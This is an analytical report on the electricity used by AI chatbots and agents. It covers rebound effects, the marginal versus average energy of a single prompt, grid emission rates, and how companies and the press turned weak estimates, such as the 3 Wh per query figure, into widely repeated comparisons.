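The rebound effect is the increase in use that follows when something becomes cheaper or more efficient. Suppose a chatbot uses 100 GWh a year and its energy per query halves. With the same number of queries, it would use 50 GWh. If lower costs led to 40% more queries, it would use 70 GWh, so the rebound would cancel 20 GWh of the expected 50 GWh saving. Consumption would rise above 100 GWh only if the improvement caused the number of queries to more than double. People often call this outcome the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal.

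Google's token counts allow a rough test of how much the rebound could explain. The company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in spring 2024 and about 480 trillion a month a year later, 49 times as many. If the energy per token fell by a factor of 33, as the energy per median prompt did, the energy used for all tokens would have risen by only about half.

Converting this to terawatt-hours requires an assumption about the length of the median prompt. If it is 500 tokens, as Bistline and colleagues assumed, Google's tokens would have used 1.8 TWh a year at the 2024 rate and 2.8 TWh at the 2025 rate. That increase of about 1 TWh is less than a tenth of the 12 TWh growth in Google's data-centre consumption in 2025. Even if greater efficiency had caused all the growth in tokens, it would explain only a small part of the growth in electricity use.

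This test has several weaknesses. It applies the energy of a Gemini prompt to tokens in all Google's products, and the two periods overlap only partly. If the median prompt had 250 tokens instead of 500, the increase would be 2 TWh. The test also leaves out training and the computers that Google rents to other companies, which efficiency may affect indirectly.

Use has continued to grow, with Google's monthly token count rising nearly sevenfold between May 2025 and May 2026. Daily requests to the Gemini app rose more than sevenfold, while its monthly users went from 400 million to over 900 million, so the average user sent about three times as many requests. Google has not published a newer figure for energy per prompt, so outsiders can't repeat the test for that year.

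Koomey and Masanet argue that demand for AI is outpacing efficiency because a new technology is spreading, and that efficiency isn't driving the growth, which would be rapid anyway. The history of data centres supports them to some extent. Data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, which led companies to pay more attention to efficiency. Growth then slowed, and electricity use rose little from 2010 to 2018, even though people used far more online services. If efficiency always created enough new demand to cancel its savings, electricity use would have risen faster in those years.

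Efficiency has probably caused some of the recent growth, though. Epoch AI points out that cheaper tokens make new uses of AI worthwhile. Most people use free chatbots, so lower costs don't change what they pay, but a drop in costs lets companies offer them longer answers and higher limits. Koomey and Masanet also note that AI developers have often used efficiency gains to train bigger models, which is also a kind of rebound but wouldn't show up in a count of queries.

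The shortage of AI chips makes rebound more likely in the short term. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while global capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. Friar writes that OpenAI would have gained customers faster with more computing power. When customers are waiting, a company that halves the energy per query can use the freed chips for other queries or for research, so its electricity use hardly falls.

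This could explain why such a large saving per prompt did not visibly reduce Google's consumption, but it does not explain an increase of 12 TWh, which required new data centres and equipment. Companies build these because they expect demand for AI and other services to grow. Nobody has measured how much of that expected demand depends on greater efficiency.

Further efficiency improvements could still limit the growth. Microsoft's simulation considers a billion queries a day, a tenth of them long. Making the service 1.5 to 3 times as efficient lowers their electricity use from 1.7 to 0.8 GWh a day, close to the 0.73 GWh they would use at present efficiency if all were ordinary queries. The calculation keeps the number of queries fixed and so assumes no rebound, though Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that lower costs could lead to more and longer answers.

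### What is measured and what is missing

The evidence for the different parts of the gap varies greatly in quality:

| Reason for the gap | Estimated size | Evidence | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a median as a mean | 1.8 times | Simulation | Mean energy per query |
| Long answers | 2.3 times, if 10% of queries are long | Simulation with an assumed share | Range of answer lengths |
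| Agents | Unknown | Estimates from a few users' logs | Number of tasks and energy per task |
| Business use through APIs | Equal to a quarter of Google's tokens | Google's token counts | Energy used for these tokens |
| AI summaries in web search | Under 4 TWh | IEA calculation | Number of summaries and energy for each |
| Training and experiments | About half of OpenAI's computing | Epoch AI estimate from reported figures | Electricity for each activity |
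| Spare capacity, networks and changing demand | 31% | Mostly assumptions, but Google metered its idle machines | Usage data from other companies |
| Data centres not focused on AI | 330 TWh | IEA model | Electricity for each kind of work |

Google could calculate the mean energy per Gemini prompt without any new measurements. Its method already records the energy used by each model and the number of prompts that model answered. Dividing the models' total energy by the total number of prompts would give the mean, and publishing both totals would let anyone check it. OpenAI could do the same for ChatGPT if the companies that own the computers it uses gave it the necessary data.

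To close the rest of the gap, companies would have to report how much of their yearly electricity use goes to training, experiments, inference and work unrelated to AI. The IEA has called for more systematic disclosure of this kind. The companies would also have to agree on who reports what, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Without a common rule, the owner and the renter could both report the same electricity, or neither might report it.

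## What changes when one person sends one prompt more or fewer?

Published energy figures for a prompt are shares of electricity that companies have already used, so they do not show how much electricity skipping a prompt would save. Someone who skips a prompt today probably saves less than the published average, because the machines stay on either way. If many people send fewer prompts for years, companies may install fewer machines, and the saving per prompt could match or exceed the average. The effect on emissions depends on which power plants then generate less.

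### The short run, with the machines already on

Elsworth and colleagues divide Google's 0.24 Wh into four parts, which respond to demand in different ways:

| Part | Energy | One more prompt now | Lasting growth in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh | Some increase, though the chips draw power anyway | More chips |
| Host computer | 0.06 Wh | Some increase, though it also draws power anyway | More host computers |
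| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | No increase, and possibly a fall | More machines in reserve |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | Slightly more cooling | More cooling and power equipment |

When an idle machine starts work, Google counts all its power as active, including what it would have drawn anyway. An extra prompt can therefore reduce the energy counted as idle by moving some of it to the active category, and this shift doesn't add to the total.

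Google doesn't publish the idle power of its machines, but figures for other servers allow a rough estimate. The server in Microsoft's simulation draws 2.7 kW when idle and 11.3 kW when busy. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) assumes 2.5 kW and 5.6 kW for a server with two H100 chips. Idle power is 24% to 45% of busy power in these servers. If it accounts for the same share of the 0.20 Wh for Google's chips and host computers, an extra prompt uses 0.12 to 0.17 Wh including overhead, or about 50% to 70% of the published figure.

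The true amount could be lower still, because a prompt that joins a batch with room to spare needs little extra machine time. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, metered a chip running a model with one billion parameters. Their results for 512-token answers show how much each request adds when the batch grows from one to sixteen:

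| Input length | One request alone | Sixteen together | Average of the sixteen | Each added request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 1,120 J | 1,600 J | 100 J | 32 J |
| 4,096 tokens | 1,360 J | 5,930 J | 370 J | 300 J |

With short inputs, an added request used about a third of the average energy per request. With long inputs, it used about four-fifths, probably because the chip has to read each conversation's stored results separately.

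An added request can also use more energy than the average request. Another test covered only reading a 512-token prompt and writing the first token. One prompt used 6.0 joules, and a second added just 0.8. But going from four prompts to eight added about 6 joules per added prompt, more than the average of 4.2 for all eight, because the chip had run out of spare capacity.

Larger models show a similar saving from batching. In tests by Luo and colleagues on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, eight requests used 8,532 joules when processed one at a time and 1,989 joules when processed together. When the requests arrived half a second apart, the total was 2,545 joules. These figures exclude idle power, so the saving comes from sharing the work. For GPT-4o there are only calculations, not measurements. Jegham and colleagues calculate that energy per prompt falls by about 45% when the batch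 grows from four prompts to eight, so twice as many prompts use only about 10% more energy in total.

In simulations reported in *Quantifying the Energy Consumption and Carbon Emissions of LLM Inference via Simulations* (2025), a chip's power rose with the number of queries and levelled off near 360 watts at about five queries per second. Once a chip is fully loaded, further queries have to wait or go to another machine.

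### The long run, when companies add machines

The machine from the earlier example draws 3,000 watts when idle and 5,000 watts while answering 10,000 queries an hour, so an extra query uses 0.2 Wh and the average is 0.5 Wh. If the company adds a machine each time lasting demand grows by 10,000 queries an hour, one query in 10,000 triggers a purchase, which adds 3,000 Wh of idle energy every hour. That averages 0.3 Wh per query. Adding the 0.2 Wh used to answer the query brings the expected effect of an extra query to 0.5 Wh, equal to the average.

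The effect is larger if the new demand comes at the busiest time of day. If all 10,000 extra queries arrive in one peak hour, the company needs another machine for that hour but may leave it on all day. The machine then uses 74,000 Wh a day, or 7.4 Wh per extra query. An extra query at night, when there are spare machines, still uses only 0.2 Wh. Companies can narrow this difference by switching off machines in quiet hours or using them for training.

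The long-run effect can also be below average, because new machines are usually more efficient than the ones already running. While AI chips are scarce, another customer may use the capacity that a skipped prompt frees, so the data centre's consumption hardly changes. Companies also order equipment well ahead, based on expected demand, and nobody has measured how much one person's habits alter those orders.

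Lasting demand also leads to more hardware manufacturing, but one extra prompt on existing machines does not. Elsworth and colleagues attribute about 0.010 of the median prompt's 0.03 grams of emissions mainly to making the chips and host computers. That is nearly a third, but it would be about a tenth if Google did not reduce the other emissions to account for the clean energy it buys. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* describes an emerging consensus that making the hardware causes fewer emissions than running it.

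### Which power plant responds?

When a data centre draws more power, a plant somewhere on the grid has to generate more. Wind and solar farms usually already generate all they can, so the extra power often comes from a gas or coal plant.

Suppose a grid gets 60% of its electricity from sources with almost no emissions and 40% from gas plants that emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh. The average is about 160 grams per kWh. If a gas plant meets the extra demand, the marginal rate, which is the emissions from each additional kWh, is 400 grams, two and a half times the average. If the operator has surplus wind power that it would otherwise waste, the marginal rate is close to zero.

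For a prompt of 0.24 Wh, the average rate gives 0.04 grams and the gas plant's rate gives 0.10 grams. Both amounts are tiny, but the choice of rate matters more for heavy use. The 3 kWh a day that Zeke Hausfather's coding agents used comes to about 0.5 kg at the average rate and 1.2 kg at the gas plant's rate.

Google's two emission rates, before and after deducting its clean energy purchases, are yearly averages, so they don't show which power plant generates more electricity when someone sends an extra prompt. The lower rate would be a reasonable guide to the emissions from that prompt only if Google bought more clean energy whenever its consumption grew, and if those purchases led to new wind or solar farms.

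In the long run, companies also respond to extra demand by building power plants. According to Ostrovsky, the nonrenewable share of data centres' energy rose from roughly 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026, partly because AI companies installed their own gas turbines. If consumption doubled over that period, about 70% of the added energy was nonrenewable. The nonrenewable share for the US grid as a whole is about 57%. These shares are only a rough guide to emissions, because nonrenewable energy can include nuclear power.

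### The precedent of video streaming

Researchers had a similar argument about online video a few years earlier. In 2019, figures from The Shift Project, a French think tank, led to headlines comparing half an hour of Netflix to driving almost four miles. The figures implied that an hour of video used 6.1 kWh. The Shift Project had confused bits with bytes, and it corrected the figure to 0.78 kWh. It maintains that it made the mistake in an interview and that the error did not affect the results in its reports.

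The IEA's *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020) puts the figure at 0.077 kWh, a tenth of the corrected one. It also tests the claim that YouTube videos use 1.66 kWh an hour. At that rate, a billion hours of viewing a day would have used over 600 TWh a year, more than all the world's data centres and data networks combined.

Part of the disagreement was about how to count the energy used by internet equipment. The older method divided a network's yearly energy use by the data it carried, which gave a fixed amount of energy per gigabyte, so video with seven times as much data was counted as using seven times as much network energy. But routers and exchange equipment draw nearly the same power however much data passes through them, so the IEA switched to an amount per hour of viewing.

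The Carbon Trust's *Carbon impact of video streaming* (2021) shows how little network power can change with traffic. The Carbon Trust advises companies and governments on cutting emissions, and Netflix provided seed funding for the work. The model gives a fixed line a constant 6.5 watts of network power, shared among the people using it, plus a small amount that grows with traffic. Switching from standard definition to 4K uses seven times the data but adds only about three-quarters of a watt. Network emissions rise by 26%, and total emissions, which include the router and the screen, rise by 1%.

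Mobile network emissions rise much more with data use. Switching a phone from its lowest data setting to its highest uses 18 times the data and raises network emissions more than sixfold. The Carbon Trust found that the model accounted for only 56% to 73% of the total energy use that three network operators reported. The model also covers only the short run, so it leaves out the equipment that operators eventually install as peak traffic grows.

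Whether that growth increases energy use depends on how fast efficiency improves, in both the short and long term, as Koomey (2021) points out in *Our new article published today in Joule*.

The precedent is a good reason not to treat an average as the energy someone saves by doing less, but it does not show that an extra AI query uses almost nothing. A home router draws about 10 watts whether or not anyone is online, while the AI servers described above draw two to four times as much power when busy as when idle. In this respect, these servers are more like mobile networks than fixed ones.

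### Sharing out a total and tracing consequences

Attributional accounting divides past energy use among the people or activities responsible for it. Consequential accounting estimates how much energy use would change if someone acted differently. The Carbon Trust illustrates the difference with a bus service. The average fuel per passenger is useful for a yearly report, but the bus uses almost as much fuel if one passenger stays at home.

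Attributional shares have to add up to the total, but the effects of individual choices do not. If a bus carries 20 people, each is assigned a twentieth of the fuel in a yearly report. One person staying at home would save almost nothing, but if all 20 stayed at home for good, the company could cancel the bus and save all the fuel.

An AI server that draws 2.5 kW when idle and 5.6 kW when busy, and is busy 30% of the time, draws 3.4 kW on average. If users counted only the extra power for their queries, 73% of the electricity would not be assigned to anyone. A company that reports its yearly emissions therefore needs an average, even though the average is a poor estimate of what one skipped prompt saves.

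### What a day of use adds up to

The comparisons below use averages, so they probably overstate the immediate effect of a few prompts. One per cent of an average US household's daily electricity use is 290 Wh, enough for about 480 chatbot messages at 0.6 Wh each, in line with Ostrovsky's estimate of more than 400. It is also enough for about 74 reasoning answers at 3.9 Wh each, or about two prompts to a coding agent at Hausfather's figure of 150 Wh each.

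Ritchie calculates that a hundred simple questions use about 30 Wh. The average American uses that much electricity in just over a minute, and the average European in two and a half minutes. For a heavy user, Ritchie assumes 24 agent tasks a day at 100 Wh each, or 2.4 kWh a day. That is enough to run a tumble dryer for one cycle or drive an electric car eight miles.

Two invented days show how much the kind of use matters:

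| Use | Light user | Heavy agent user |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions at 0.3 Wh | 15, or 4.5 Wh | 30, or 9 Wh |
| Reasoning answers at 3.9 Wh | 1, or 3.9 Wh | 5, or 19.5 Wh |
| Images at 1.2 Wh | 1, or 1.2 Wh | None |
| Prompts to a coding agent at 150 Wh | None | 20, or 3,000 Wh |
| Total | About 10 Wh | About 3,030 Wh |
| Share of a US household's daily electricity | 0.03% | 10% |

Given the uncertainty in Hausfather's estimate, the heavy user's total could be from about 1,200 to 5,800 Wh. Giving up all the ordinary questions and reasoning answers would reduce that total by less than 1%, while sending one fewer agent prompt would reduce it by about 5%. At this rate, the light user would take about ten months to use as much energy as the heavy user does in one day. Adding one five-second video, at 940 Wh, would raise the light user's total for the day nearly a hundredfold.

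### Are the comparisons fair?

The percentage depends on what the electricity is compared with. Ritchie's 2.4 kWh is about 7% of US electricity use per person, which includes factories, shops and offices. It is about 8% of an average household's electricity, or around 20% of one person's share in a home of two or three. It would be a much smaller share of all the energy a person uses, including fuel for cars and heating.

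A comparison can also apply the energy use of a typical query to a user who isn't typical. Garland and Heneghan criticise a *Washington Post* article about students' use of chatbots, which equated 100 questions with heating a burrito. The article multiplied the energy use of a median query, about one second of microwaving, by 100. Garland and Heneghan calculate that multiplying a typical figure by the number of visible prompts understates an institution's energy use by a factor of about 3.4, because some requests are very long and some start extra model calls. With that correction, 100 questions use as much energy as nearly six minutes of microwaving, instead of under two.

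The correction is probably too large for students who ask only short questions, because it reflects a university's mix of chat, coding and agents. Even with that mix, the electricity used per person is small. Garland and Heneghan estimate that a university with 20,000 students uses 17.3 MWh a year for AI queries (range 3.1 to 47.1). If students accounted for all of it, each would use about 2.4 Wh a day. In Garland and Heneghan's 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents, each would use about 39 Wh a day.

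Both sides of a comparison should also cover the same equipment. Willison (2025), a software developer, calculated that a ChatGPT prompt at 0.34 Wh equals 5 to 10 seconds of Netflix, using an IEA estimate that the agency had since lowered. With the IEA's newer figure of 0.077 kWh per hour of streaming, the prompt equals 16 seconds. But about 72% of that streaming energy goes to the viewer's television or other device, while published figures for a prompt generally leave out the user's laptop. If we count only the energy used in data centres, one prompt equals about five minutes of streaming by the IEA's figures and 16 minutes by the Carbon Trust's.

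Including the user's device can also make the prompt look less important. A laptop that draws 20 watts uses 0.33 Wh in a minute, about as much as the data centre uses for the answer.

These comparisons leave out what the person would have done without AI. If a prompt replaces five minutes of searching on that laptop, and the person then switches the laptop off, the prompt saves about 1.7 Wh and uses 0.3 Wh. If the laptop stays on, the prompt doesn't save that energy. An agent job that uses 150 Wh would have to replace seven and a half hours of laptop use to break even, and more if the person keeps working while the job runs.

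The same question applies to streaming. Watching a film at home causes far fewer emissions than driving to a cinema, but it reduces emissions only if the viewer would otherwise have driven. Easy access also leads people to watch more.

What people do with AI's answers could raise or lower energy use by more than the electricity the prompts use. Koomey and Masanet give the examples of AI that helps a building waste less heat and AI that makes oil cheaper to extract. They recommend that researchers measure energy use before and after people start using a new AI system.

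## How have companies and the press presented the two measures?

Most people learn about AI's electricity use from news articles and company announcements, which usually compare it with something familiar, such as a web search, an oven or a country. For about two years, the most common comparison was that a ChatGPT query uses 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search. That comparison combines a 2009 figure for the energy used by a search with a remark that was about money rather than energy.

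### The origin of the 3 Wh figure

In January 2009, Google responded to claims that a typical search uses half the energy needed to boil a kettle and causes 7 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, a figure from Harvard researcher Alex Wissner-Gross. Google (2009) put the energy at 0.0003 kWh (0.3 Wh) and the emissions at 0.2 grams. The two emissions estimates seem to differ in what they count. According to Willison (2009), Wissner-Gross appeared to divide Google's total emissions, including those from spare capacity, by the number of searches, while Google counted only the servers that process a search. Google says its energy figure also includes some work done before the search, such as building the search index.

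In February 2023, John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Inquirer's *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023) carries the full Reuters story, which is about the cost of running chatbots. That cost included buying AI chips as well as electricity, so a tenfold difference in cost does not mean a tenfold difference in energy. Hennessy expected the cost to fall quickly, calling it "a couple year problem at worst".

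Eight months later, de Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, multiplied Google's 0.3 Wh by Hennessy's ten to get about 3 Wh per query. De Vries, a researcher in Amsterdam who studies the energy use of digital technology, also made a second calculation:

1. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers.
2. If each draws 6.5 kW all day, they use 564 MWh a day.
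3. Dividing this by an estimated 195 million requests a day gives 2.9 Wh per request.

De Vries wrote that the result was "at most" 2.9 Wh, because servers rarely draw their full power all day. The second result agrees with the first but only weakly confirms it, because it also depends on high assumptions. Epoch AI found that SemiAnalysis had assumed that ChatGPT reads 4,000 tokens and writes 2,000 for every query.

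The 3 Wh figure is a small part of de Vries's paper, which is mainly about AI's total electricity use. In the paper's worst case, Google adds a chatbot to every search and its AI uses about 29 TWh a year, as much electricity as Ireland. De Vries considered this unlikely, partly because the servers would cost about $100 billion and Nvidia could not make them fast enough. He preferred a projection based on Nvidia's expected sales, in which the 1.5 million servers it might ship in 2027 would use 85 to 134 TWh a year at full power. He warned against expectations that were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

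His per-query figure was about ten times as high as later estimates for an ordinary text query, but his projected total was not too high. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, already above the top of his range for 2027, although that figure also includes cooling and servers from other years and manufacturers. An error in the energy per query is therefore not evidence that forecasts of the total are wrong in the same direction.

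### How the press repeated it

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit research organisation, included the 2.9 Wh figure in a 2024 report, and many journalists then cited EPRI. The Star's *Power grab* (2024) credits the tenfold difference to EPRI and the bank Goldman Sachs, and Trindade Pereira (2025), writing for Euronews, also credits EPRI. AFP's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025) and Gizmodo Australia credit the IEA. The identical numbers suggest that the three organisations were repeating the same estimate, though someone who read all four articles could conclude that each had measured ChatGPT's energy use.

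Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, examined 100 news articles that Google News listed in April 2025 for the search "ChatGPT energy consumption". They sorted them as follows:

| Content of the article | Share |
|---|---|
| 3 Wh per query, or ten times a Google search | 53% |
| Another precise figure for a query | 22% |
| Worldwide figures for data centres | 11% |
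| Other topics, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek | 8% |
| A call for transparency or caution | 5% |

Luccioni and colleagues write that the first two groups, 75% of the articles, gave estimates without mentioning uncertainty or even citing a source. This claim is probably too strong, because Trindade Pereira's article, their example for the largest group, names EPRI. So some of the 75% must have cited an organisation that had only repeated the figure.

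The sample also can't show how often the press writes about data centres' total electricity use, because a search for ChatGPT's energy consumption will mostly return articles about ChatGPT and may miss one about Ireland's power grid. The analysis is better evidence of how widely one weak estimate spread among articles about chatbots.

Luccioni and colleagues blame the lack of company data more than the journalists. On OpenRouter, 84% of tokens in May 2025 went through models whose developers had disclosed no data that could be used to estimate their environmental impact. Two of the four authors worked at Hugging Face and Salesforce, the companies behind the AI Energy Score rating, which would benefit from more disclosure. Still, OpenAI and Google could have corrected the 3 Wh figure in 2023 or 2024 by publishing their own figures.

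In 2023, the comparison with a search correctly conveyed that a chatbot's answer takes much more computing than a list of links. But a ratio doesn't show whether either amount is large. Gilbert (2025), in *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*, accepts 2.9 Wh per message for the sake of argument and calculates that running an electric oven for an hour uses as much energy as 1,379 ChatGPT messages. The ratio suits journalists, who need a short comparison, and campaigners who want people to use AI less, but it does little to help readers judge how much their own use matters.

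Later articles corrected the figure for ChatGPT but kept the old one for Google. PC Gamer's *New research says ChatGPT likely consumes 10 times less energy* reports Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh and concludes that a query uses about as much energy as a Google search. The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* is more careful and specifies that the comparison is with a search in 2009. Gilbert points out that a search today could use more energy because of AI summaries, or less because of better chips and data centres. Without a current figure for Google searches, the claim that a ChatGPT query uses the same energy is no better supported than the claim that it uses ten times as much.

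### The bottle of water and the five cars

The claim that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water spread in a similar way. AFP cites an academic estimate that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, uses about half a litre of water for 10 to 50 responses. According to Gilbert, the press widely reported that a full conversation uses a 500-millilitre bottle. A blog from the Wilson Center, a US think tank, says a single 100-word email uses 16 ounces, which is almost the same amount. The water use per response therefore differs by a factor of up to 50 between these claims.

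Some of the difference between the estimates could be real, because water use depends on the model, the climate and the type of cooling. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT energy emergency* reports that one email uses between 235 millilitres of water in Texas and 1,408 in Washington state. The company figures are far lower. Sam Altman's is 0.000085 gallons per query, or about a third of a millilitre, and Google's is five drops. Comparing water use to a bottle makes it easy to picture but leaves out the model, climate and type of cooling behind the estimate.

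A 2019 study is the source of a similar claim about training, that producing one AI model emits as much as five cars do over their lifetimes. The study's figure of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent was for an automated search through many possible model designs, which few developers ever carry out. In the same study, training an ordinary model emitted as little as 12 kg. AFP nevertheless reports that training one large language model emits about 300 tonnes. By 2025 that figure was too low for some models, since Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family. Luccioni and colleagues, one of whom led the 2019 study, found the five-cars claim in 9% of the articles they analysed.

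### Ovens, televisions and cheeseburgers

Companies prefer to compare a query with a household appliance. Altman, quoted by Adolf, wrote that a query's 0.34 Wh is "about what an oven would use in a little over one second". Google compared its figure of 0.24 Wh with watching television for less than nine seconds. These comparisons are correct if the oven draws about 1,000 watts on average and the television about 100. Gilbert's oven, which uses 4 kWh in an hour, would use 0.34 Wh in about 0.3 seconds.

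Google was already making such comparisons in 2009. Its post about searches notes that an adult's body burns 0.3 Wh in about ten seconds. The Register's *Google blames cheeseburgers for destroying the planet* (2009) mocks a Google executive's follow-up post comparing searches with newspapers, orange juice and cheeseburgers. In 2009 and 2025, the company presented its low figure as a correction to much higher public estimates. The earlier critics raised a valid point about which energy use to count, but the estimates that Google corrected in 2025 were too high for ordinary text prompts.

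These comparisons are useful to someone who worries about asking a chatbot a few questions a day, but they leave out how many questions everyone asks in total. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per query, the 2.5 billion queries ChatGPT receives in a day would use enough electricity to run a 1,000-watt oven for 97 years. The Decoder criticises Altman for not mentioning that people probably send ChatGPT more requests than they once sent to Google.

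Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* notes that Google's figure excludes image and video generation and the training of models. Savannah Goodman, a Google manager, told reporters that the company began with text because it was the most consistent type of request, and that experts had reached little consensus on how to measure even that. For text prompts, Google chose a fairly wide boundary that includes idle machines and cooling.

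Climate scientist Zeke Hausfather writes in The Climate Brink that the company numbers are "basically right" but "increasingly divorced from how AI is actually being used today". He estimated that his coding prompts over eight weeks used 170 kWh. At the published energy of a chat prompt, they would have used about 0.3 kWh. Couch had made the same objection in January 2026, arguing that the debate focused on a "median query" and ignored coding agents.

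Google's emissions figure of 0.03 grams per prompt deducts the clean energy the company buys, so it partly reflects the company's energy contracts. Before Google published the figure, Luccioni and colleagues had criticised the rules that allow this deduction. They argue that companies should have to report emissions based on the local grid instead.

A small per-query figure reassures AI companies' customers and gives the companies a strong answer to the 3 Wh claim, but that doesn't mean they published it in bad faith. Google explained its method in detail and called for common standards, while OpenAI gave only a number. Willison (2026) complains that the major AI companies still refuse to fully quantify their energy use. He considers Mistral's 2025 report the best available, although it did not separate training from inference.

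Companies also cite totals when these are favourable. A 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group claimed that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030, and a 2023 report that Google commissioned from the same firm repeated the claim. Luccioni and colleagues found that neither report shows how the worldwide saving was derived from individual projects. The claim helps companies that want governments to see AI as a climate solution, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the 0.24 Wh figure.

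### Countries, households and shares of the grid

Articles about the total electricity use of data centres usually compare it with that of countries. AFP reports that the consulting firm Deloitte expects data centres to use 1,000 TWh in 2030, about as much as France and Germany combined. IEA head Fatih Birol compared the agency's similar projection with Japan's consumption. Both amounts are about 3% of the world's electricity, which sounds much smaller.

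Comparing data centres' electricity use with a country's gives a fair idea of how many power stations and power lines they may need, but it can also lead readers to attribute all the electricity to chatbots. AFP's article is about generative AI, but its forecast covers every data centre, including those that store email and stream films. Gilbert writes that people routinely confuse generative AI, AI and data centres, and puts AI at only 14% of data-centre energy. That share is now out of date, but even in 2025 AI-focused data centres accounted for less than a third of the total.

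Gizmodo Australia and AFP also changed the meaning of an IEA forecast. The agency expected data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies together to use 620 to 1,050 TWh in 2026, up from 460 TWh in 2022. Gizmodo Australia reports that this consumption would equal at least Sweden's or Germany's. Sweden uses well under 200 TWh a year, so the comparison only makes sense for the increase of 160 to 590 TWh. AFP attributes the IEA's middle forecast of 800 TWh to data centres alone, although the figure includes cryptocurrencies.

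According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, one rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could have the peak power demand of 65 households by 2027. Engineers can use this figure to plan how much power and cooling to bring to a small space. It gives little indication of the energy used per user, because a single rack can answer questions from far more than 65 households.

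Percentages of a grid's electricity are most useful with a place and a date. Trindade Pereira reports that data centres could account for almost a third of Ireland's electricity demand by 2026, which matters to Irish grid planners but does not describe most countries. Tom's Hardware's *AI may eventually consume a quarter of America's power by 2030* reports a warning from the chief executive of the chip designer Arm. Epoch AI mentions estimates of around 10% for AI in 2030. A US Department of Energy report cited by Axios projects 6.7% to 12% for all data centres in 2028.

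Campaigners use forecasts of high electricity use to argue for limits on new data centres, and utilities can use them to justify new power plants. Arm presents its chip designs as energy-efficient, so warnings about electricity use also help to sell them. These interests are a reason to check who made a forecast and what it includes, though they don't make it wrong.

### Is the total the only figure that matters?

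Space Daily's *The energy debate around AI keeps anchoring on the watt-hours* (2026) argues that public debate focuses on the wrong scale. The article accepts Epoch AI's figure of 0.3 Wh for a typical query, but says the 415 TWh that data centres used in 2024 is what "actually matters". It quotes de Vries as saying that AI's exact share matters less than the fact that data centres will use several per cent of the world's electricity.

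This is a good argument about power grids and climate policy, which depend on totals. It also doesn't rely on the mistaken inference that AI as a whole uses little energy because a single query does.

Space Daily's description of total data-centre electricity use as the "figure that actually matters" is less convincing as a general rule. The total doesn't help a person decide whether to worry about asking a chatbot for a recipe, or help a company work out which of two models uses less energy. It also doesn't show how much of the electricity AI uses. Space Daily reports that AI servers accounted for only about 15% of data-centre demand in 2024. Its total was also a year out of date when the article appeared in June 2026, because the IEA had already published the 2025 total of 485 TWh.

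Emphasising totals suits people who want governments and companies, rather than individual users, to act. It can also suit heavy users, whose own consumption looks negligible beside a worldwide total. Gilbert supports using both measures, but for different questions. He sees little environmental reason to discourage people from using ChatGPT, but wants governments to consider making AI companies report their electricity and water use.

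### Errors in turning one figure into the other

Many articles multiply a per-query figure by the number of queries to get a total. Balkan Green Energy News' *ChatGPT consumes enough power in one year to charge over three million* reports a calculation by BestBrokers, a broker-comparison website. BestBrokers multiplied 2.9 Wh per prompt by 78 billion prompts a year to get about 227 GWh, enough to charge 3.13 million electric cars once. Although 2.9 Wh is a high figure for one prompt, the total is less than 0.06% of the electricity data centres used in 2024.

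RTInsights' *AI Prompts are Real-Time Energy Pits* multiplies Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt by another company's 2.5 billion daily requests to get 600 million watt-hours, or 0.6 GWh, a day. That is about 0.2 TWh a year. Expressing the total in watt-hours makes it sound enormous, and the headline suggests the opposite of what Google intended with the same figure. The calculation also treats the median as a mean and assumes that Google's figure applies to the other company.

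If Google answered its 9 billion daily searches with a chatbot, at 2.9 Wh each instead of 0.3 Wh, their electricity use would rise from 1 TWh to 9.5 TWh a year, an increase of 8.5 TWh. Trindade Pereira reports an additional demand of nearly 10 TWh. Tom's Hardware writes that Google's consumption would rise from 1 TWh to at least 11 TWh, apparently adding the energy for chatbot answers to that of the searches they would replace. It also confuses the electricity used for searches with that of the whole company, which was 18.3 TWh in 2021 according to de Vries.

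*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency ITU, uses this kind of multiplication to describe a future in which a billion people have ten agents each, and every agent makes 1,000 requests a day. At 0.2 Wh per request, the agents would use 2 TWh a day, about 2.5% of the world's electricity. The scenario has 4,000 times as many daily requests as ChatGPT had in 2025, and the 0.2 Wh figure is for a chatbot. Hausfather's agents used about 12 Wh per model call, which would raise the total to 120 TWh a day, more than all the electricity the world uses. The scenario shows that many small amounts can add up, but it cannot serve as a forecast.

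Other articles combine incompatible estimates. Tom's Guide gives 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT query, then calculates that 17 million Americans sending one query a week would use 121,517 MWh in a year. That total implies 137 Wh per query, 47 times the first figure. At 2.9 Wh, the total would be about 2,600 MWh. The Wilson Center's blog repeats the claim that a query uses ten times as much energy as a Google search, which implies about 3 Wh, but then compares generating a 100-word email with running 14 LED bulbs for an hour, which would use about 140 Wh.

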